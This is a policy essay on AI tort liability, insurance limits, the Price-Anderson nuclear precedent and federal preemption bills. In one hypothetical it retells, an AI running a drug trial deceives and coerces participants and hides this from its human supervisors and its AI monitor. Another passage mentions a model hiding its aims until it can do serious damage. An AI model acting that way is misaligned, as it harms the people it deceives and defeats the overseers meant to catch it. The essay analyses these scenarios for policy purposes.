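### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can be unable to pay a court judgment for far less than $1 trillion. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while Kentucky's suit against it was still open. People injured by a bankrupt company usually become unsecured creditors, who are paid only after the bankruptcy costs and lenders with a claim on particular assets.

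Suppose a small developer goes bankrupt and its business sells for $40 million. Its lenders take $15 million and the bankruptcy costs $5 million, which leaves $20 million. If 50 families have valid claims of $4 million each, they get 10 cents on the dollar. The buyer can often take the business free of those claims and keep running the same chatbot.

A company can also pay out its money before its victims sue. In August 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired back its founders. Much of the money reportedly went to Character.AI's shareholders. Two months after the deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death. The deal may have had nothing to do with liability, but people with later claims couldn't collect from money the company had already paid out.

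Garcia could also sue Google, and a rich co-defendant helps when the main defendant runs out of money. A plaintiff with a trillion-dollar claim against one of the largest developers may have no richer co-defendant to sue.

### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

If a court can't collect from a developer after a catastrophe, it might be able to collect earlier through punitive damages, as the law professor Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would charge the developer for the catastrophe it had risked.

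Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. When it struggles to find volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and the weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages.

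A developer would take the full $2 billion into account only if it knew the smaller accident was certain to happen. Otherwise the award has to be larger. In the earlier example, the developer must expect to pay an extra $9 billion a year to close the gap. If a related $50 million accident has a 20% chance of happening each year, the punitive damages have to be $9 billion divided by 0.2, or $45 billion, which is 900 times the harm.

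The rarer the warning accident, the larger the award has to be:

| Yearly chance of the $50 million accident | Punitive damages needed | Multiple of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $18 billion | 360 |
| 20% | $45 billion | 900 |
| 9% | $100 billion | 2,000 |
| 5% | $180 billion | 3,600 |

The award takes everything the developer owns at 9% and is more than the developer can pay at 5%, so at 5% the judgment-proof problem returns in the case that was supposed to solve it.

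### Limits on punitive damages

Punitive damages have traditionally required malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that plaintiffs probably couldn't prove either in most AI cases. He thinks state courts can drop this requirement. That may be true where judges created it, but a California statute requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and the San Francisco judges hearing many of the chatbot suits can't repeal it.

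The Supreme Court's limits on the size of punitive awards are a bigger obstacle. In 1996 it rejected a $2 million award to a man who learned that BMW had repainted the car he bought as new, because the award was 500 times his $4,000 loss. In 2003 the Court said that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of the harm would satisfy due process, and that when the harm is already large, an equal amount may be the most a court can add. Even at nine to one, a court could award only $450 million in punitive damages for the $50 million accident, 1% of the amount needed in the example.

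Some precedents are more helpful to Weil. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld an award of 526 times the harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more than it did. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld awards of about 37 times the harm to two guests bitten by bedbugs at a motel that knowingly rented infested rooms. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that a wrongdoer who often escapes punishment should pay more when he is caught, which is close to Weil's argument.

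In 2007 the Supreme Court said that the potential harm considered in calculating punitive damages must be harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury can't punish a company directly for injuring people outside the case. That excludes nearly everyone who would die in an AI catastrophe. A legislature can abolish the requirement to prove malice, but not this limit, because it comes from the Constitution. It could try a civil penalty payable to the state instead, although courts can also strike down grossly disproportionate fines.

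### What if developers prevent only the warnings?

Weil recognizes that his remedy could fail if warning accidents are too rare for developers to worry about paying for them, or if the cheapest ways to prevent those accidents do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He doesn't see strong reasons to expect either.

The second possibility seems more worrying than he suggests. If the developer facing a $45 billion award could buy a $1 billion filter that stopped nearly all the $50 million accidents but did nothing about the catastrophe, the filter would save it almost $9 billion a year in expected punitive damages. The $2 billion containment system would then again save it only about $500 million, so it would have no financial reason to buy that too. The public would still face the whole $10 billion risk, with fewer warnings. A model that hides its aims until it can do serious damage might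 cause few small accidents even without a filter.

Weil would base the size of the award partly on how closely the smaller harm is correlated with the catastrophic risk. A developer would then gain less from suppressing accidents that have little to do with the catastrophe, but the jury would have to make another difficult estimate, that of the correlation.

Large awards also encourage secret settlements. Victims who have lost $50 million between them might accept $500 million to settle quietly, which is ten times their loss but only about 1% of the award the company would risk at trial. Weil also discusses diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. This would reduce the victims' windfall but give them even more reason to settle before a verdict.

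Juries would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If a jury in the example put it at 0.1% instead of 1%, the award would fall from $45 billion to $4.5 billion, and experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten. Weil replies that any programme to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. He adds that a jury can study how a particular system failed, while a regulator has to decide before it fails. This is a good reply about the quality of the evidence, but a regulator can revise a mistaken rule the next year, and a company can't expect to recover a mistaken $45 billion award after paying it.

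### Should liability only fill the gaps?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung cited Weil's work in an article for the legal website Lawfare but reached a different conclusion. By Weil's account, they think tort law can't deal adequately with very large harms and should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. They also worry that courts will adapt too slowly, that strict liability will discourage useful innovation, and that some developers will irrationally ignore the threat of damages.

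Weil wants liability to be the center of AI policy. He argues that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies that train them, and are better at requiring established precautions than at getting companies to invent new ones. New precautions are very important because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable models reliably safe. A company that has to pay for every accident, even when it wasn't careless, has a reason to look for them.

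He suggests addressing the worry about slow courts with legislation that announces the rules in advance. For developers who ignore the danger, he suggests compulsory insurance, with more coverage required as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors provided enough capital to go without insurance.

Weil gives up much of his argument with that last proposal, as he partly admits when he calls it a hybrid, because a rule against deploying a model without an insurer's approval is a licensing system run by insurers. On the largest losses, van der Merwe and colleagues describe current law more accurately, since no American court is likely to approve damages of 900 times the harm. But their plan needs a regulator, and the United States doesn't have one for frontier models.

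Weil also accepts that liability can't address some dangers at all. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI might respond by taking less care and then cause an accident. Meta would have contributed to the accident, but no court would plausibly hold it liable. Liability also works badly across borders, and Weil doubts that the United States and China could agree to enforce each other's judgments.

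### Why correlated losses defeat pooling

Pooling risk works well when losses are independent, like warehouse fires in different states. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because an AI system fails. The expected total loss is $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the actual total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million. An insurer that charges each customer $10,000 a year and keeps another $30 million in reserve can nearly always pay every claim.

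Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and one bad update would make it fail everywhere. On average, one year in 100 would bring $10 billion of claims, and the other 99 would bring none. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs about $10 billion available at all times. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, that adds $500 million a year, and the price of a policy rises from $10,000 to about $60,000. Finding more customers doesn't help, because they would all make claims in the same year.

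*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* quotes Aon's Kevin Kalinich, who says insurers can't afford a mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk." One person familiar with OpenAI's insurance said its coverage limit was much lower than the reported $300 million.

Insurers could not cover a $1 trillion loss even if they shared it. American property and casualty insurers had combined capital of roughly $1.1 trillion at the end of 2024, and they need it for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they cover. A catastrophe that damaged the whole economy would also reduce the value of the stocks and bonds insurers hold.

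Governments can help with some losses too large for developers and insurers to pay. After many insurers stopped covering terrorism following the September 11 attacks, Congress created a federal programme in 2002 that pays most of insurers' losses from a very large attack. Under the programme, the government also asks insurers to estimate their total losses in hypothetical disasters, such as a cyberattack that disables several cloud platforms. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes a similar exercise for AI. CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's reporting system. The exercise could help estimate the size of a catastrophe, and the database could help estimate how often small accidents happen, but neither would show how likely a catastrophe is.

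### Anthropic's warning about its own insurance

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

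Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company also disclosed uncapped indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and an uncapped one has no maximum. Such promises can also make losses correlated. If a developer indemnifies thousands of customers against the same kind of claim, one flaw in its model could lead all of them to ask for payment at once.

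Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement with authors either. EconoFact calls that settlement the largest copyright settlement in history, but it was only 0.15% of the $1 trillion loss in the example.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants because one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and required them to insure themselves up to the limit. Congress has amended the act several times and in 2024 extended it through 2065.

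The act now pays for an accident at a large reactor in layers:

1. The operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If that isn't enough, all the operators contribute to an industry pool after the accident. They owe up to about $158 million for each reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year, plus a possible surcharge for legal costs.
3. Liability stops when this money runs out. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the total is roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but hasn't set any money aside.

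The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusts the amounts in the pool for inflation every five years, most recently in 2023. After a serious enough accident, operators lose most of their usual defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

The system has never faced a very large claim. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion, or nearly 12 times the American limit.

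The pool gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, because an accident at one plant could cost all of them money. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. Frontier developers could use a similar arrangement, since they understand each other's technology better than most insurers do. But there are only a few of them, and five developers would have to contribute $200 billion each to cover a $1 trillion loss.

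Weil reports that van der Merwe and colleagues see the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model for AI. He objects that the act relieves companies of responsibility for the worst accidents. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear power, which regulators know how to make safe, but not for frontier models.

The earlier example supports him. Suppose five developers each bought $500 million of insurance and owed up to $3.1 billion to a pool, which would produce the same $16 billion limit. The developer with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss would expect to pay $31 million a year to the pool for its own catastrophe, plus about $5 million for insurance. Its expected cost would be $36 million instead of $1 billion, so the cap would give it much less reason to be careful than it has now.

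Congress could require the insurance and the pool without the cap. In 1957 it had to offer companies some protection to get reactors built, but AI developers are already building frontier models without such protection.

### Which parts would need legislation?

| Measure | Could courts do it alone? | Could a legislature do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for dangerous AI | Possibly, by treating it as abnormally dangerous, like blasting | Yes |
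| Punitive damages without malice | In some states, but not in California | Yes |
| Awards of hundreds of times the harm | Only if the Supreme Court relaxes its limits | It can't override those limits |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Yes |
| A compulsory industry pool | No, though developers could start a voluntary one | Yes |
| A general cap on liability | No | Yes, but only Congress could apply it nationwide |
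| A public safety fund financed by punitive damages | No | Yes |

State legislatures could adopt several of these measures themselves unless Congress preempted them. The hardest choice would be how much insurance to require. Requiring $1 trillion of cover would amount to a ban on frontier models, because nobody sells that much. A $5 billion requirement might be possible if insurers expanded, and it could lead them to inspect developers' laboratories, but it would leave 99.5% of a $1 trillion loss uninsured.

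## How the channels strengthen or weaken one another

A law requiring developers to buy insurance would do little if nobody could successfully sue them. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, their comments on a policy report that had suggested insurance as a tool. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm. If victims can sue, the developer's insurer expects to pay $1 million a year and has a reason to reduce the risk. If Congress gave the developer immunity, the insurer could sell the compulsory policy for almost nothing without asking about safeguards.

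The history of cyber insurance supports this. In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and other states followed. The cost of the notices and the lawsuits they prompted gave many companies a reason to buy insurance.

Lawsuits also depend on insurance. In 2001 the law professor Tom Baker reported on interviews with injury lawyers in Connecticut, who usually settled for what the insurer would pay and seldom pursued a defendant's own money. If an insurer excludes harm caused by AI from a small clinic's policy, a lawyer who works for a share of the damages may turn down patients injured by the clinic's AI.

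### Safety policies as evidence of reasonable care

A developer's published safety policy can help either side in court. If the company promised a test and skipped it, the plaintiff can use the policy to show that the company knew of the precaution and thought it practical. Weil and Arnold note that a company that followed good practice can offer that as evidence of reasonable care.

Neither kind of evidence settles the case. In 2002 Indiana's supreme court overturned a verdict for a woman who had slipped on a puddle at a Walmart, because the trial judge had told the jury that the store's rules tended to show what the store considered ordinary care. The court reasoned that a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires, and that penalizing it for doing so would discourage good rules.

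Frontier developers have the same reason to promise less. Bullock (2026) says in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. A plaintiff would find little in it to quote. But xAI's competitors publish more, and a plaintiff could use their policies to show what a careful developer does.

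A contract clause is less useful to the public. In 1928 New York's highest court rejected a warehouse owner's suit against a water company whose failure to keep up the pressure in a city's hydrants had let his building burn down. The company had made its promise to the city, not to him. Similarly, people injured by a model probably couldn't sue just because its developer had broken the government's AI clause. But if the developer had sent an agency the required notice that the model's guardrails had weakened, that notice would be excellent evidence of what the developer knew.

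### Using one case's documents in another

Tobacco litigation shows how much one case can help the next. In 1998 Minnesota's settlement with the cigarette companies forced them to make millions of pages of internal documents public. The Justice Department relied heavily on such documents in its own case against the companies, and in 2006 a judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

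Plaintiffs can sometimes get documents from earlier lawsuits without a settlement like Minnesota's. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers California said it strongly favors giving people in related lawsuits access to them. Sharing is easier still among the 33 suits against OpenAI that are coordinated in San Francisco.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would produce more documents. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The bill would exempt independent verifiers' assessments from public records requests. Journalists couldn't use those requests to get the assessments, but the exemption wouldn't by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's copy.

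### Indemnities, arbitration and secret settlements

Indemnities can shift the cost of an accident away from the company best able to prevent it. Weil and Arnold would let businesses divide liability by contract, because a well-informed customer can ask for a lower price in return for taking on a risk. They make an exception for harm to outsiders, who had no chance to bargain. A developer indemnified by a large bank might be less careful, while an indemnity from a startup with $2 million in assets would cover little of a $50 million claim. Most of these contracts are private, so how far they have changed developers' behavior is conjecture.

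Arbitration replaces the judge and jury with a private decision-maker, usually in hearings closed to the public. A Texas mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character Technologies had tried to force her family into arbitration because of terms her son had accepted at 15. A win in arbitration sets no precedent, and other families may never see the evidence. But people who never accepted the terms can still go to court, and so can the government. In 2002 the Supreme Court let a federal agency sue on behalf of a worker who had agreed to arbitrate.

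Confidential settlements can hide a danger that a lawsuit has uncovered. General Motors quietly settled claims over a faulty ignition switch before it recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 claims for deaths. Florida has tried to prevent this since 1990 with a law that voids agreements to conceal a public hazard. A family that needs money may still prefer to settle in secret, because the company will often pay more for confidentiality.

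### The incentive not to write things down

A company's lawyers may want it to keep fewer records if plaintiffs can obtain them. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing reports, or restricted who could read them, so that the findings wouldn't help people suing the company. This made it harder for the company's own engineers to learn from the attack.

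Lawyers at AI developers are probably also tempted to discourage written records of risks. A safety researcher who describes a dangerous capability in an email may help her colleagues fix it, but the email could also be used as evidence in a future trial. Reporting laws reduce the problem by requiring developers to keep some records even if their lawyers would prefer not to.

Employees can also reveal what the records omit. Bullock complains that the Great American AI Act, the June draft in Congress, would protect only those who report violations of federal law. A researcher who reported a lawful but very dangerous experiment would not be protected.

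### What preemption would remove

None of the federal bills has passed, and the FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in January. Sponsors of later bills may still borrow its wording, including the few phrases that determine whether injury suits survive.

The most important phrase is "common law", the law that judges develop case by case, including negligence. The June draft expressly preserves common-law remedies, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. But Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* quotes a clause that protects generally applicable law, "such as a body of common law".

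| Draft | State law it would displace | State law it would spare |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | General laws, common-law remedies, and rules on use or deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | General laws that don't target developers, child protection, rules for deployers, and state purchasing |
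| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Laws on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk | General law, including common law |

Ordinary injury suits would probably survive all three. The FRONTIER Act leaves the most doubt because it doesn't mention common law and displaces any state "requirement" on the subjects it covers. In 2008 the Supreme Court said that "requirement" normally includes the duties courts enforce in injury suits. Negligence law should still qualify as a general law, since it isn't specific to AI. The claim most likely to be displaced would be that a developer should have warned the public about its tests for catastrophic risks, because the bill covers that kind of disclosure.

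The FRONTIER Act could threaten California's suit over the Hugging Face attack more than a claim for damages. It would stop states from enforcing an "order" that imposes new auditing or reporting duties on a developer. If a California judge ordered OpenAI to hire outside testers and report escapes to the attorney general, the company could argue that the Act blocked the order. The state would reply that it was enforcing a general law. The June draft displaces more state law overall but protects such an order better, because it expressly spares common-law remedies.

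The June draft would also limit state legislatures more than state judges. A court could declare frontier development abnormally dangerous and impose strict liability as a common-law remedy. If a legislature wrote the same rule for frontier developers alone, the developers could argue that it specifically regulated development. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect, so a state couldn't save a rule about training just by calling it a rule about deployment. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock reads the draft too broadly, because it covers only model development, not AI development in general.

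Federal agencies would lose some of their existing power too. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on that ground. The FTC could still sue over a false safety claim, but it couldn't use its power over unfair practices to stop a model because it posed such a risk.

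The Senate negotiators' bill is harder to judge because it had no text in September. Unless the text says otherwise, companies will argue that its federal duty of care replaces whatever a state jury would require. A House Democrat's October draft would instead make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

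### When obeying a statute is a defence

A developer that obeys every safety statute can still lose an injury suit, because courts usually treat these statutes as minimum standards. Compliance is evidence of care, but it isn't conclusive. Violation is stronger evidence of carelessness. In California, a court presumes that a company was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law aims to prevent.

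A legislature can make compliance a complete defence to liability. Michigan did this in 1996 for drugs with federal approval, and repealed the rule in 2023. Weil and Arnold say that giving AI developers such protection in return for light duties, such as publishing information, would be historically unusual and would leave them little reason to take any precaution the statute didn't list.

Compliance can also defeat a suit that conflicts with federal policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a claim against Honda over a car without a driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. The Court did so even though the federal statute said that compliance did not exempt a company from common-law liability. Such a clause therefore helps plaintiffs but doesn't guarantee that they can sue.

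A developer might try Honda's argument under the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their precautions were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier approved, the developer could argue that a jury should not weigh those benefits and risks again. This argument seems weaker than Honda's because a private verifier hired by the developer, rather than a federal regulator, would have made the judgment.

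The FRONTIER Act would give the verifiers themselves almost complete immunity. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Bullock worries that auditors paid by AI companies will compete to be lenient. The threat of a lawsuit would normally discourage this, but under the bill the main deterrent would be losing the license.

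### A biological attack

Suppose an American developer's tests show that its new chatbot would give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, beyond what he could find online. Engineers propose a stronger filter that would delay the release by a month. The executives release the chatbot with a weaker filter. A terrorist gets around that filter, and his attack kills 200 people and seriously injures 1,000.

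Before the attack, perhaps nobody outside the company knows about the test results. The future victims have no injury to sue over yet. A state attorney general could try a public nuisance suit but would have to show that disaster was likely. The FTC or a state could act more easily if the developer had publicly denied that its model gave such help. An agency that had bought the chatbot could test it and stop using it, but the terrorist could still use it. An insurer could insist on the stronger filter, but a rich developer could do without the insurance.

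The federal government could act fastest. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock calls the legal authority for this action potentially questionable. The FRONTIER Act would provide clearer authority and help the government learn of the danger. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

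After the attack, the families could sue for negligence, and the developer's rejection of the filter would be strong evidence of carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil thinks the families would probably lose if the developer had instead used the best safeguards available, even if those safeguards were inadequate and the developer should have held the model back. He compares this to a car accident, where courts ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He therefore wants strict liability. Weil is probably right about how most courts would reason, though a bold judge could apply Learned Hand's formula to the release itself.

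The developer would blame the terrorist and could cite useful precedents. Federal appeals courts rejected suits against fertilizer makers over the 1993 World Trade Center and 1995 Oklahoma City bombings, holding that the makers weren't legally responsible for what the bombers did with an ordinary farm product. The families would answer that the fertilizer makers never met the bombers, while this developer's model talked to the terrorist and helped him. They could cite a 2003 ruling that let September 11 victims sue the airlines and Boeing because a hijacked plane crash was the kind of danger that airport screening and cockpit doors should guard against.

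The developer's own tests and the terrorist's conversations with the model would help the families prove that he needed it. A separate federal law lets victims of international terrorism sue those who knowingly assist it, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a claim against Twitter, which had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else. Offering a model with a weak filter probably wouldn't count as knowing assistance either.

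At $5 million for each death and $1 million for each injury, the damages would be $2 billion. A large developer could pay that, though its insurance might cover only a small part. If the attack killed 100,000 people, damages for the deaths alone would be $500 billion, and most of the families' claims would go unpaid.

Congress might then step in. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, it limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a public fund, which paid about $7 billion to victims and their families. Most gave up the right to sue in return. A similar rescue would get money to victims faster than a trial, but a developer that expected a rescue would have less reason to prevent an attack.

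### If the weights were public

If the developer had published the model's weights, the terrorist could have run the model on his own computer and removed its safeguards. The company would have no account to ban and no record of his conversations, so investigators would need to find his computer. The families would have to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless.

Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable even if someone else had modified its model. Companies can usually escape liability for product changes they couldn't foresee, but people routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models. A developer might also claim that publishing weights is protected speech.

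Precautions have to come before a developer publishes a model's weights, because an emergency order couldn't delete copies from thousands of private computers. The order would cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights could also count as a substantial modification that requires a new risk report. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the June draft spares state rules on distribution, so states might keep some power to restrict publication. But the draft also treats a developer's decision that a model is safe enough to deploy as part of development, which states couldn't specifically regulate.

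### If the developer were abroad

An American court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has enough connection to the place where the court sits. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that a New Jersey man who had lost four fingers in a British machine couldn't sue its maker in New Jersey, because the company hadn't aimed its sales at the state. A foreign developer that sold subscriptions to Californians would be easier to sue in California than one that only posted its model online.

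Collecting damages could be harder than winning the case. Weil notes that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment if the developer has few assets in their country. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. China had not taken part in the case, so Missouri had to look for Chinese assets to seize.

If the families could not collect from a foreign developer, they would look for an American company that had hosted the model or built it into a product. That company's insurer might ask harder questions about a foreign model, since the company could end up paying alone. Purchasing rules work better for foreign models, because an agency can refuse to buy one without having to collect anything from its developer.

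### If the model were never released

A terrorist could still use an unreleased model by stealing it or working for the developer. Consumer protection law and purchasing terms would be nearly useless before the attack, as they are for other models kept inside a laboratory. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover internal use, and large developers would generally have to send the Commerce Department a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use.

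An injury suit might be easier to win if the attacker had used a stolen model. The developer couldn't argue that it had sold a useful product to millions of people and one of them had abused it. The court would have to decide whether the developer had taken enough care to protect a dangerous model from theft.

The 2001 anthrax attacks led to a close precedent. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in the attacks, and his widow sued the federal government and a private research company, alleging that the anthrax had come from a laboratory with poor security. In 2008 Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory working with such material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to keep it from people who might misuse it. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011, eight years after she sued, without admitting liability.
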